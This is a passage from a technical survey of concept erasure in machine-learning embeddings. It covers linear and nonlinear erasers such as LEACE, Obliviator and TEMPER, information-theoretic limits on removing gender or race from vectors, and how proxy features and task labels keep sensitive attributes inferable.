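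Orthogonalisation uses the attribute to compute the treated vector, so in principle it can add information about the attribute, which LEACE cannot do. Suppose an entry takes only whole-number values and averages 2.0 in one group and 2.3 in the other. After the subtraction, values in the first group are whole numbers and those in the second are 0.3 below a whole number, so anyone can tell the groups apart. Real embeddings are not this tidy, but only an audit with nonlinear attackers could rule out a subtler version of the problem.

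For patients whose attributes are missing, Weber and colleagues propose correcting the diagnostic classifier's weights instead, which requires attributes only for its training data. This serves the fairness aim but leaves the vectors unchanged. The classifier's accuracy still differed between groups of patients after orthogonalisation, which they take as a sign that the attributes and the diagnoses are related in more complex ways. They describe extending the method to nonlinear effects as "non-trivial" and leave it to future work.

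## Removing nonlinear traces, and what it costs

Linear erasers fail on two groups with equal means but different spreads, because a classifier can tell them apart once it has x² as an extra input. A possible remedy is to compute such inputs first, then apply a linear eraser to the longer vector. This gives a guarantee only against linear classifiers that use the same inputs, so later methods are instead designed to make the treated vector independent of the attribute.

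### Linear erasure in a kernel space

In the earlier example, x has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other, so x² averages 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. If we apply LEACE to the pair (x, x²), it replaces x² with its overall mean of 5 and leaves x unchanged, because the two entries are uncorrelated. Logistic regression on the resulting pair, (x, 5), gives everyone a 50% probability of belonging to each group. But an attacker can still square x and identify the group correctly 74% of the time, as before.

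Kernel methods use many more extra inputs. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two vectors are, and equals the dot product of two longer feature vectors, φ(x) · φ(x′), without requiring them to be computed. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applied a linear eraser to such features to remove gender. This worked reasonably well against attackers using the same kernel, but other nonlinear attackers still recovered gender. Changing the type of kernel, or even its settings, changes the features, so an eraser fitted to one set does not necessarily protect against classifiers that use another.

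Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, confirmed the weakness on GloVe word vectors. After kernel erasure, a linear classifier predicted gender with 60.0% accuracy, but a support vector classifier with a curved boundary reached 96.2%.

Their own method, Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), extends INLP to neural networks. It trains a small network whose score f(x) is positive for one group and negative for the other, then moves every vector towards the boundary where the score is zero:

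x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

IGBP then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats the process. If f is linear, each step is an INLP projection. On BERT's vectors of biographies, IGBP lowered a neural attacker's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. The attacker did much worse than it did after linear methods, but still far better than chance.

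### A measure of any kind of dependence

Two variables are independent exactly when no function of one has a nonzero covariance with any function of the other. The *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) turns this into a number. It uses one kernel for the treated vectors R and another for the attribute Z, finds the pairs of functions in the two feature spaces that covary most, and adds up the squares of their covariances σ₁, σ₂ and so on:

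HSIC(R, Z) = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

The functions must have a fixed size, since otherwise some very jagged function would fit the noise in any sample. For n people, the usual estimate is

(1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

where K contains the similarity of every pair of treated vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts averages.

The formula is simpler for two equally large groups, if L is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then

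(S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₀₁) / 8

where S₁₁ and S₀₀ are the average similarities within each group and S₀₁ is the average similarity between groups. In the example with different spreads, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives average similarities of 0.58 within the narrow group, 0.23 within the wide one and 0.30 between them. HSIC is therefore about 0.025, so it detects the difference that the means conceal. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, all three averages are zero and so is HSIC.

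A value of zero therefore implies independence only if the kernel can distinguish any two distributions. Such kernels are called *characteristic*, and the Gaussian kernel is one. The guarantee also applies to the value for the whole population, but an eraser's developer has only a sample.

A small nonzero HSIC is hard to interpret. If every x in the example is divided by 10, HSIC becomes more than 50 times smaller, but the attacker can undo the change by multiplying by 10. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore have to fix the scale of the vectors, or training could appear to succeed just by shrinking them.

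### Obliviator: many small steps

Obliviator, introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, uses HSIC to measure dependence between the vectors it releases and the attribute. If HSIC is zero under a characteristic kernel, no transformation of the vectors can help an attacker recover the attribute. Requiring zero HSIC is stricter than requiring linear erasure inside a kernel space, and the problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator repeats two steps.

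In the *encoder step*, a small neural network transforms the vectors. Training minimises

HSIC(R, Z) − τ₁ HSIC(R, X) − τ₂ HSIC(R, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(R, W)

where X is the original vector, Xᵢ is the vector at the start of the current round, and W is the task label. The weights τ set how much each kind of information matters. The last term is optional, and Obliviator without it is "unsupervised". The terms for X and Xᵢ are useful even when task labels are available. HSIC adds many patterns into one total, so training can sacrifice a weak pattern without much effect on the loss. A pattern that is only weakly visible in relation to W may be more visible in relation to X.

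In the *realignment step*, Obliviator finds functions of the new vectors that covary strongly with X, Xᵢ and W but have zero covariance with the attribute. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it can be solved directly. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round, which makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to find.

The gradual approach matters because hiding the attribute conflicts with keeping everything else. When the researchers trained a single encoder without realignment, accuracy on both gender and profession fell, then levelled off and oscillated before the removal was complete. A deeper encoder did not solve the problem. In one test with a deeper encoder, neural attackers scored at chance while a support vector classifier reached about 80%. After the realignment step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well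 as the support vector classifier, so they had failed earlier because of a training problem.

The last traces take longest to remove. On BERT vectors, unsupervised Obliviator took 483 seconds to reduce gender accuracy to chance, including 324 seconds to reduce it from 60%. On vectors from BERT fine-tuned to predict profession, the whole process took 4,364 seconds, including 4,226 seconds to reduce accuracy from 63% to chance.

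### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* keeps the HSIC penalty on the attribute but preserves other information in a simpler way. An encoder e turns the original vector x into a treated vector of 512 entries. A decoder d then tries to reconstruct x from the treated vector and the person's true attribute value z. Training minimises

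average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), Z)

The decoder receives z separately, so the treated vector only needs to contain the other information required to rebuild x. The method uses no task labels, and the decoder is needed after training only for steering.

The reason for using reconstruction comes from information theory. If the treated vector R is computed from X alone by a fixed rule and is independent of Z, then

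I(X; R) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z)

The first term on the right does not depend on the eraser. The second is the uncertainty about x that remains given both the treated vector and the attribute, and it is zero if the decoder can reconstruct x perfectly. An eraser that achieves independence and allows perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information as any eraser that achieves independence can. HSIC(R, X), which Obliviator uses for the same purpose, lacks this property because it changes with the scale of the vectors and the choice of kernel.

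Both conditions can hold at once if x is built from the attribute and other content U that is independent of it. Data about people rarely meets this assumption; profession, for example, correlates with gender. The paper tested the assumption on artificial data in which one of three coordinates of U became steadily more dependent on the attribute. Attackers stayed at chance throughout, the two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, and the dependent one was gradually lost. The theorem also describes an ideal result that training may not reach.

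### The cost on biographies and tweets

Both papers use Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Always guessing "male" is right for 53.7% of them. The table gives approximate profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage, from the comparison in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The range for Obliviator covers the versions with and without task labels.

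| Language model | Attacker on gender | Profession, untreated | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 80.5 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | – | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 84.8 | 50–70 | 76 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 83.4 | 66–74 | 81 |

Even the better method lowers BERT's profession accuracy by more than six points. The comparison uses the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

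With more capable models, Obliviator preserved more profession accuracy at the same level of gender leakage. LLaMA and DeepSeek both did better than BERT, while GPT-2 gave nearly the same trade-off as BERT. The Obliviator paper attributes this to more disentangled representations, in which gender and profession overlap less. It infers that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models also differ in the length of their vectors, which have 768 entries for BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 for LLaMA and 4,096 for DeepSeek.

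The two papers also differ on how much task performance is still lost. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes the loss on DeepSeek with task labels as mild. In the later comparison, profession accuracy in that setting was at most about 70% after Obliviator, nearly 15 points lower than before removal.

The other standard tests use two sets of tweets with race labels based on dialect. The task is to predict sentiment in one set and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other. After Obliviator, attackers predicted race at close to chance on both sets, compared with 9 to 13 points above chance after the best earlier method. Obliviator lost little accuracy on either task when it had task labels but noticeably more when it didn't, presumably because a yes-or-no label accounts for only a small part of what a vector contains and is easily lost.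 The autoencoder used no task labels, yet it matched supervised Obliviator on the mention task and beat it on sentiment at low leakage.

The loss of task accuracy also depends on how closely the task and the attribute are related in the fitting data. In a separate experiment with vectors from another model, Obliviator reduced an attacker's accuracy on race to 55%. When each sentiment class contained equal numbers of tweets in the two dialects, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets in the other, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. The paper attributes this larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but part of it was unavoidable because sentiment itself predicted race in that data.

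### How complete the removal is

The main attacker in the autoencoder tests was a neural network with five hidden layers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also tried three other kinds of attacker on the BERT vectors of biographies, training each from scratch. The last column shows how accurately the same kind of classifier predicted profession.

| Classifier | Gender | Profession |
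|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6 | 73.3 |
| Support vector classifier | 54.3 | 75.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 74.8 |

All three were within about three points of the 53.7% achieved by guessing. This is much stronger evidence than the failure of a single network, especially because the groups are nearly the same size. The results for the sentiment tweets are harder to interpret because the groups are unequal. An attacker can then learn a good deal about who is more likely to belong to the smaller group without changing its best guess for anyone.

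Using a test that needs no classifier, the researchers found that some dependence remained in both sets of tweets. They computed HSIC between the vectors and the race labels on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance alone would produce. They repeated this on 20 separate samples. If the vectors and race were independent, about one of the 20 should be significant by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none was significant. With 2,000 tweets, four were significant in each set, and with 5,000, 13 were significant for the mention task and 10 for sentiment. Untreated vectors gave a significant result every time. The autoencoder had therefore greatly reduced the dependence without eliminating it, and an attacker with enough data might be able to use what was left.

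### Steering with the same decoder

Because the decoder takes the attribute as a separate input, it can also change the attribute. For example, encoding a woman's biography and giving the decoder the value "male" produces a vector for a similar biography of a man. On BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA vectors, an existing gender classifier assigned the new gender to more than 99% of the converted vectors. Shifting each vector by the difference between the group means did almost as well, so this result alone is weak evidence for the new method.

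The difference was clearer with new attackers. In a test on Llama-2-7B, they identified the original gender from 78.1% of unchanged vectors, 63.3% of vectors converted by the decoder, and 93.8% of vectors shifted by the mean difference. The direction of the shift depends on the original gender, so the shift probably reveals it. The decoder hid gender better but lost nearly seven points of profession accuracy.

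Converting a language model's internal vectors while it writes text is harder, because small reconstruction errors accumulate. When researchers replaced each vector h outright to make the model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, the output became unusable. They therefore kept the original vector and added only the change that the decoder makes when the attribute goes from z to z′:

h + β [ d(e(h), z′) − d(e(h), z) ]

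With β = 1, the text's average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and its fluency stayed about the same.

### TEMPER: keeping a classifier uncertain

TEMPER, the eraser that Öztürk and colleagues developed for face recognition, turns a face vector x into Wx + b, which has far fewer entries than x, and rescales the result to length one. The eraser is almost linear, but it is trained against nonlinear classifiers.

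An auxiliary classifier, consisting of a neural network and a linear model, learns to predict gender from the treated vectors. The map then changes so that the classifier's answers become as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities q:

−Σ q(z) log q(z)

For two groups, the classifier's entropy is highest when it gives each a probability of 50%. Training a map to make the classifier wrong would be a mistake, because an attacker can reverse reliably wrong answers. Öztürk and colleagues prove that if the classifier always gave the true probabilities and the groups were balanced, maximising its average entropy would minimise the mutual information between the vectors and gender. The real classifier only approximates those probabilities, so the proof is a reason to choose this objective but doesn't guarantee that mutual information is minimised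 in practice.

Two precautions help the classifier detect gender information that remains in the treated vectors. It receives standardised vectors, so the map can't evade it by squeezing them together. It also trains on treated vectors from earlier steps, in case the map moves gender information back to a direction that the classifier has stopped using.

The easiest way to make the classifier uncertain is to give everyone the same vector. A *relational term* discourages this by comparing pairs of photographs of the same person, x and x′, with their treated versions, r and r′:

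average of (r · r′ − x · x′)²

If two original vectors have a similarity of 0.7 and the map makes all vectors identical, their similarity after treatment is 1 and the penalty is 0.09. Training also uses a decoder that reconstructs the face vector from the treated vector and a separate code for gender, much as in the autoencoder method.

Öztürk and colleagues start with PCA truncation and change parts of the method. The table shows the results with 42 dimensions. Acceptance is the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts at the one-in-a-thousand threshold used earlier.

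| Version | Acceptance | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|
| PCA truncation only | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| Full TEMPER | 81.0 | 51.7 |
| No decoder or stored vectors | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| No decoder, stored vectors or relational term | 70.9 | 53.6 |
| Full TEMPER, random start | 81.9 | 65.8 |
| No stored vectors or relational term, random start | 1.7 | 71.8 |

The relational term raises acceptance by 13 points and slightly lowers leakage. When the full method starts from random values instead of PCA, recognition stays intact but gender is much easier to predict. Without the relational term and stored vectors, a random start destroys recognition and still leaves substantial leakage.

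Öztürk and colleagues tested a more flexible transformation, which did worse. They took the version without stored vectors or the relational term and replaced its linear map with a neural network that produced 480 entries. Acceptance fell to 0.4%, and leakage was 64.3%. Much of TEMPER's success comes from discarding dimensions. With 22 dimensions, PCA truncation gives 58.4% gender leakage, and the training lowers this only to 52.2%. With 256 dimensions, leakage never fell below 95.5%, however much weight the training gave to privacy.

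TEMPER also looks less effective when attackers train on photographs from the test collection. Gender leakage is then 53.6% for the 42-dimension setting in the table. For ethnicity, where chance is 25%, leakage is 28.7% and 30.0% for the two best settings, both above the 27.5% limit for "near chance".

### What perfect erasure has to lose

These losses come partly from imperfect methods and partly from the problem itself. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the unavoidable loss for an eraser that receives only the vector X, without the attribute. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors and that groups have none in common.

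If the treated vector R is independent of Z, the information it keeps is limited by

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The erased vector R depends on the attribute Z only through the original vector X, so I(R; X) equals the information R carries about X and Z together. This is the sum of what R carries about Z, which is zero, and what it carries about X once Z is known, which is at most H(X | Z). The eraser therefore loses at least H(X) − H(X | Z), which is the information X contained about Z.

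Suppose there are eight equally likely vectors, four belonging to women and four to men. Identifying one of them takes 3 bits of information. An eraser can pair each woman's vector with a man's and release only which pair a vector belongs to. This reveals nothing about gender and keeps 2 bits, the most that the bound allows.

Pairing is harder when the probabilities differ. Suppose the women have two possible vectors, each with probability 50%, and the men have two with probabilities of 90% and 10%. No fixed rule can keep any information here without revealing gender, because no pair of vectors is equally common in both groups. An eraser that draws random numbers can do better by using three outputs:

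- The women's first vector always gives output A. Their second gives B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time.
- The men's common vector gives A five times out of nine and B four times out of nine. Their rare vector always gives C.

Outputs A, B and C then have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in both groups, so the output reveals nothing about gender. It keeps 0.73 bits of information about the original vector, again the maximum. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* builds its erasers by matching the groups' distributions in this way. The autoencoder method uses a fixed rule, which is one reason its theorem needs the content and the attribute to be independent.

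An eraser can always make its output independent of the attribute by giving everyone the same output. It can also keep some information whenever there are more possible vectors than attribute values. In that case, we can give each vector a score, not all of them zero, so that the scores average zero in every group. The eraser then outputs the result of a coin toss whose probability of heads is one half plus a small multiple of the vector's score. Heads comes up half the time in every group, but the output still carries some information about the vector.

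*An Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Minimum Cost to Erase Information* (2018) considers the simplest case, in which the secret is the data itself. It proves that, without a source of randomness, the best way to erase the secret is to overwrite all the data with a single repeated symbol.

These results assume an ideal eraser that knows the probability of every vector. Real vectors rarely repeat, so developers have to estimate the groups' distributions from samples. The same framework shows that an imperfect eraser that keeps u bits about the vector must leak at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the attribute. In the example with eight vectors, keeping 2.5 bits means leaking at least half a bit about gender.

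### Why identity and independence conflict

Face recognition meets a stricter limit. Gender, as recorded in these data sets, is a fixed property of each person. Öztürk and colleagues point out that if a treated vector determines who someone is, it also determines that person's gender, so

H(Z | R) = 0

Independence would require H(Z | R) = H(Z), which is greater than zero whenever the data contain more than one gender, so R cannot both determine gender and be independent of it. In the pairing example, the eraser hides gender only because a woman and a man share each number, which makes them impossible to tell apart.

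A vector that identifies a person can still hide their gender from an attacker who doesn't already know it. Suppose a system gives each person a random code. The code identifies its owner, so anyone with a list of names and genders can look up the owner's gender. But an attacker who has only other people's codes and genders cannot learn a rule that predicts gender from a new code. TEMPER aims for this weaker protection.

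## Why correlated features keep the attribute inferable

Erasure can remove the direct encoding of an attribute from a vector and still leave features that correlate with the attribute. A model often needs some of those features for its task. A biography with every "she" deleted may still mention a nursing degree, which suggests that its subject is a woman. The degree is also good evidence of her profession, so a model that predicts professions would probably be less accurate without it.

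Whether such proxies survive depends on how the erased content was chosen. If a person lists words or picks a direction by hand, the proxies outside that choice survive. An eraser fitted to labels of the sensitive attribute, such as LEACE or Obliviator, cannot distinguish a proxy from the attribute's own trace, because both appear in its fitting data as dependence between the vectors and the labels. It therefore removes the proxies it can detect, along with any information in them that the task needed.

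### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

Early methods for word vectors used a hand-picked direction. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and removed it from every word that isn't gendered by definition. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors to concentrate most of the gender information in the last coordinate. Users could then delete that coordinate, which is equivalent to applying a mask with a single zero.

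Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the vectors these two methods produce. They left out explicitly gendered words such as "mother" and labelled the rest by their position between "he" and "she" in the untreated vectors, so "petite" counted as female and "rookie" as male. In one test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without seeing the labels. In another, a nonlinear support vector classifier learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and predicted the labels of the other 4,000. The table shows the percentage of words classified correctly in each test.

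| Method | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
| Deleting the gender coordinate | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

Removing one direction barely changes which words are close together. Suppose two word vectors of length one have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. Removing that direction lowers their dot product by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and their similarity after rescaling is 0.58. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and its gender association can still be inferred from these neighbours after its own gender component is removed.

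These percentages come from the most stereotyped words, so they overstate how well the tests would do on ordinary vocabulary. They also predate methods that use labels to learn which directions to erase. INLP, one such method published a year later, hid gender in similar word vectors from linear classifiers but not from a neural network.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

Many of the tests above use biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios*. They gathered 397,340 biographies from the web and took each person's gender from the pronouns. To test how much gender information would remain without the obvious clues, they then deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr".

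Occupation is itself a proxy for gender, so the study balanced the sample to remove its influence. It kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and drew 1,000 of each, for a total of 42,000. Knowing someone's occupation then no longer helped in guessing their gender. A logistic regression on the words in the biographies still predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network did so 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

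The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Some of these are nearly as explicit as a pronoun, so deleting more words would have removed part of the leak. But De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) later tried to extend the list automatically. They used RoBERTa, a larger language model, and data that again had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Deleting the explicit clues lowered a probe's accuracy on gender from 90.7% to 68.8%. They then repeatedly trained a classifier to predict gender from the remaining words, each time deleting the ten words most predictive of each gender.

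Each round turned up new proxies. They included "children", "families" and "nurse" for women, and "software", "sports" and "companies" for men. Because many of these words point to a profession, Orgad and colleagues repeated the process with nurses only. The proxies then included "midwife" and "faculty" for women, and "emergency", "mental" and "forces" for men. Several of these words probably describe specialisms within nursing, so a recruiter would have good reason to read them.

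### Weak proxies in combination

Weak proxies can combine into a strong one, as in the earlier example with 101 features. In the seven data sets that Ceccon and colleagues tested, the AUROC for predicting a sensitive attribute from all the other features ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in US employment records to 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays.

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) report in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* that a representation can order people mainly by a trait even when it was not trained to predict anything. They used a self-organising map, a square grid of units that each hold a prototype vector. For each person, training finds the unit whose prototype is closest to that person's features, then moves that prototype and those of neighbouring units towards the features. Each person then gets three coordinates: the closest unit's row, its column, and the distance between its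 prototype and the person's features.

One data set contained answers to 22 survey questions on ethics and morals from five countries, without the respondents' ages. No question's correlation with age exceeded 0.35. Yet the distance coordinate had a Spearman correlation with age (a measure of how well two rankings agree) of 0.85 in Canada and between 0.52 and 0.73 elsewhere. In US census data, Bingham and colleagues also dropped every column whose correlation with the withheld trait exceeded 0.3. The map's correlation with the trait was still 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income. Five other ways of computing embeddings, including PCA and autoencoders, reached at most 0.44, even with a linear regression fitted to the trait.

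The size of these correlations needs checking. The Canadian map has 4.28 million parameters in about 194,000 units, was trained on only 4,018 respondents, and was used to compute the correlations on those same people. With so many units per person, the distance to the closest prototype may partly be an artifact of training. A better test would be whether a nonlinear classifier could predict the ages of new respondents from the same answers. The other studies give firmer support to the more modest conclusion that dropping the strongest proxies leaves a usable signal in the weak ones.

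Proxies can also expose a sensitive attribute to people who see neither the vectors nor the inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, describes experiments by Duddu and Boutet on model explanations, which show how input features influenced a prediction. Proxies could make these explanations differ between groups even when the sensitive attribute was absent from the training data and the inputs. The review recommends comparing any such attack with what the proxies alone reveal.

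### What the task label reveals by itself

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attacks that use a model's outputs with a classifier that has no access to the model. The attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer one missing trait. On census data, the best attack using the model's outputs identified race with 83% accuracy. The classifier without access reached 82%, and always guessing the most common race gave 78%. The attacker learned almost nothing from the model beyond what could be inferred from correlations in the population.

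For a representation, *imputation* means inferring the sensitive attribute Z from the task label W alone. He et al. show how well this can work when Z and W are both binary. Let a be the share of people with the sensitive trait who have W = 1, let b be the share of people without it who have W = 1, and let β = a − b.

Suppose the attacker simply uses W as the score, and compares a random person with the trait to a random person without it. The person with the trait scores higher if they have W = 1 and the other has W = 0, which happens with probability a(1 − b). They tie if their labels are the same. Adding half the probability of a tie gives

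AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½ [ ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ] = ½ + β/2

If β is negative, the attacker reverses the scores, so the general formula is

AUROC = ½ + |β|/2

This is the *imputation ceiling*. No other score computed from W does better, because W has only two values and the attacker can only choose which to rank higher.

For example, suppose a representation is meant to predict who works in health care, in a population where 80% of women but only 30% of men do. If we use this label to predict gender, scoring health care workers 1 and everyone else 0, a random woman outscores a random man with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. They tie with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and ties count as half, which adds 0.19. The task label alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, however the representation is changed.

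An attacker who sees only the vectors must first use them to predict W. If the vectors contain nothing about gender beyond what W reveals, and a classifier labels 90% of the people in each class correctly, the predicted labels differ between the groups by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The more accurately the vectors predict W, the closer the AUROC gets to 0.75. Vectors can also reveal more about gender than the task label does, as in the balanced biographies, where β was zero for every occupation. The attacker can then exceed the ceiling set by the label.

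A medical example from He and colleagues uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88%) also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. That makes β about 0.77 and the ceiling about 0.89. Knowing only that a patient has a pneumothorax raises the estimated chance of a chest tube from 7% to 39%.

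### Why a useful representation reveals more than its task

The task label itself gives away some traits. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a mild assumption, any useful representation reveals more than the label and what can be inferred from it. Least-privilege learning, the goal this result rules out, is named after the computer security principle of giving each program only the access it needs for its job.

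The proof assumes that for every input x, each possible label has a probability above zero, so no input completely determines its label. This is realistic for subjective labels, such as whether a face is smiling, because people can disagree about them. The proof also assumes that the sets of possible inputs and labels are finite.

A representation R satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

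P(best guess of S from R and W is right) / P(best guess of S from W alone is right) ≤ 2^γ

Here S can be anything that depends on the input and its label, with or without randomness. With γ = 0, seeing the representation never helps an attacker who already knows the task label. Utility is defined similarly, as the base-2 logarithm of how many times more accurate predictions of W from R are than guessing. The theorem is that utility can't exceed γ. It also holds if utility is the mutual information between R and W.

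If a representation raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on a task with two equally common labels, its utility is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. Some attribute must then exist that an attacker given the representation can infer at least about 1.8 times as accurately as an attacker given the task label.

As an example of such an attribute, suppose there are two equally common kinds of photograph, A and B. People label 90% of A and 10% of B as "smiling", and the representation reveals the kind. A clerk then files the photographs in ten folders. Among those labelled "smiling", kind A goes into the first nine folders at random and kind B goes into the tenth. Among those labelled "not smiling", kind B goes into the first nine at random and kind A goes into the tenth.

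Each folder holds 10% of the photographs with a given label, so an attacker who knows only the label finds the right folder 10% of the time. An attacker who also has the representation is right one time in nine for photographs of the kind that fills nine folders and every time for the other kind, which gives 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 20% overall. The representation therefore doubles the attacker's accuracy, which is more than the factor of 1.8.

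The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it could be a harmless one, like that folder number. Stadler and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with real attributes, using about 13,000 photographs of faces labelled for 12 attributes, such as "smiling", "attractive" and "male". For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility for the task, even after allowing for what the task label revealed. For instance, a network trained to detect smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white.

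They then retrained each network to hide the attribute it leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every network the leakage of another attribute exceeded the network's utility. These networks learned to hide the attribute during training, but the theorem covers any way of producing a representation, including erasing the attribute after training.

The theorem does not apply if the input fully determines the label. In that case, the operator can release the label itself, which reveals nothing more. When the label is uncertain, even a model's single best guess reveals slightly more than the true label does, because the guess depends only on the input. If people have agreed to reveal the model's prediction, though, releasing only the prediction stays within that agreement. Releasing a vector of several hundred entries is much harder to defend on those grounds.

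### Protecting one named attribute

It is still sometimes possible to hide a single attribute chosen in advance, such as gender, as Stadler and colleagues acknowledge. How much this reduces accuracy on the task depends on how closely the attribute is related to the task. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) proves that the less an attacker can learn about a fixed attribute, the higher the minimum error of any classifier that uses the representation for the task.

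If removal is complete, the vectors are independent of gender, so any classifier that uses only the vectors must assign W = 1 to the same share q of women and men. The true shares are a for women and b for men, so the classifier's error rate is at least |q − a| among women and at least |q − b| among men. For any q, these two error rates add up to at least |a − b| = |β|.

In the health care example, the two error rates add up to at least 0.5. With equal numbers of women and men, the classifier is wrong about at least 25% of people, however good the eraser is. If the trait and the task label are unrelated, β is zero and this limit disappears.

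### Removing the proxies, accepting them or changing the task

Removing proxies along with the trait makes most sense when the task labels are unjust. Ceccon and colleagues imitated discriminatory records by changing favourable training labels to unfavourable ones for members of a disadvantaged group, then tested the models on the original labels. In an income data set with strong proxies for gender, they compared the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified. The gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21 when they changed 20% of women's favourable labels, and to 0.55 when they changed all of them. In an employment data set with weak proxies for ethnicity, changing all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels widened the corresponding gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

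A model needs proxies to reproduce that kind of discrimination. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the strongest proxies one by one, false labels did less damage. But deleting proxies would be harmful for the chest X-rays, because the features that predict a tube include the signs of the disease doctors are looking for.

For the X-rays, it is more sensible to accept what the diagnosis reveals about chest tubes. Anyone entitled to know that a patient has a pneumothorax can already estimate the chance of a chest tube, so degrading the diagnosis would not protect the patient's privacy from them. Task-conditional erasure instead aims to remove only what the vectors reveal about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

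This argument is weaker when people don't know what they are revealing. Stadler and colleagues point out that someone who lets a service rate their attractiveness may not expect the rating to carry information about gender, as it does in the study's data. They suggest that providers test for the most sensitive attributes and tell users the results.

The argument also depends on the attacker knowing the correlation. Jayaraman and Evans tried to find Hispanic patients in hospital records from Texas. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of its 100 most confident guesses, and an attack that used a model's internal neurons was right for 64%. With 50 records, imputation was right for 24% and the attack on the model for 50%. An attacker can therefore use a released model to learn the correlation that imputation depends on.

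Changing the task is the only response that lowers the imputation ceiling without changing the population. If an employer replaced a label that applies to 80% of one group and 30% of the other with one that applies to 60% and 50%, the ceiling would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. This is worth doing when the old label was a poor measure of what the employer wanted to know. Arrest records, for example, partly measure where the police patrol, and past diagnoses partly measure who could get to a doctor. Erasing information from the vector cannot correct such a label, because the fault is in the target. But collecting new labels takes time and money, and relabelling cannot remove a correlation that is real, such as the one between collapsed lungs and the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them.

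### Proxies that nobody has labelled

An eraser can work without a list of proxies if it has labels for the sensitive attribute. LEACE, for example, detects any feature with a linear relationship to the attribute, including features nobody has identified as proxies. Without labels, it can't be fitted. A feature is a proxy only in relation to a particular trait, and the same unlabelled vectors could come from a population where coordinate 37 correlates with religion or from one where it doesn't, so no calculation on those vectors alone can distinguish the two cases.

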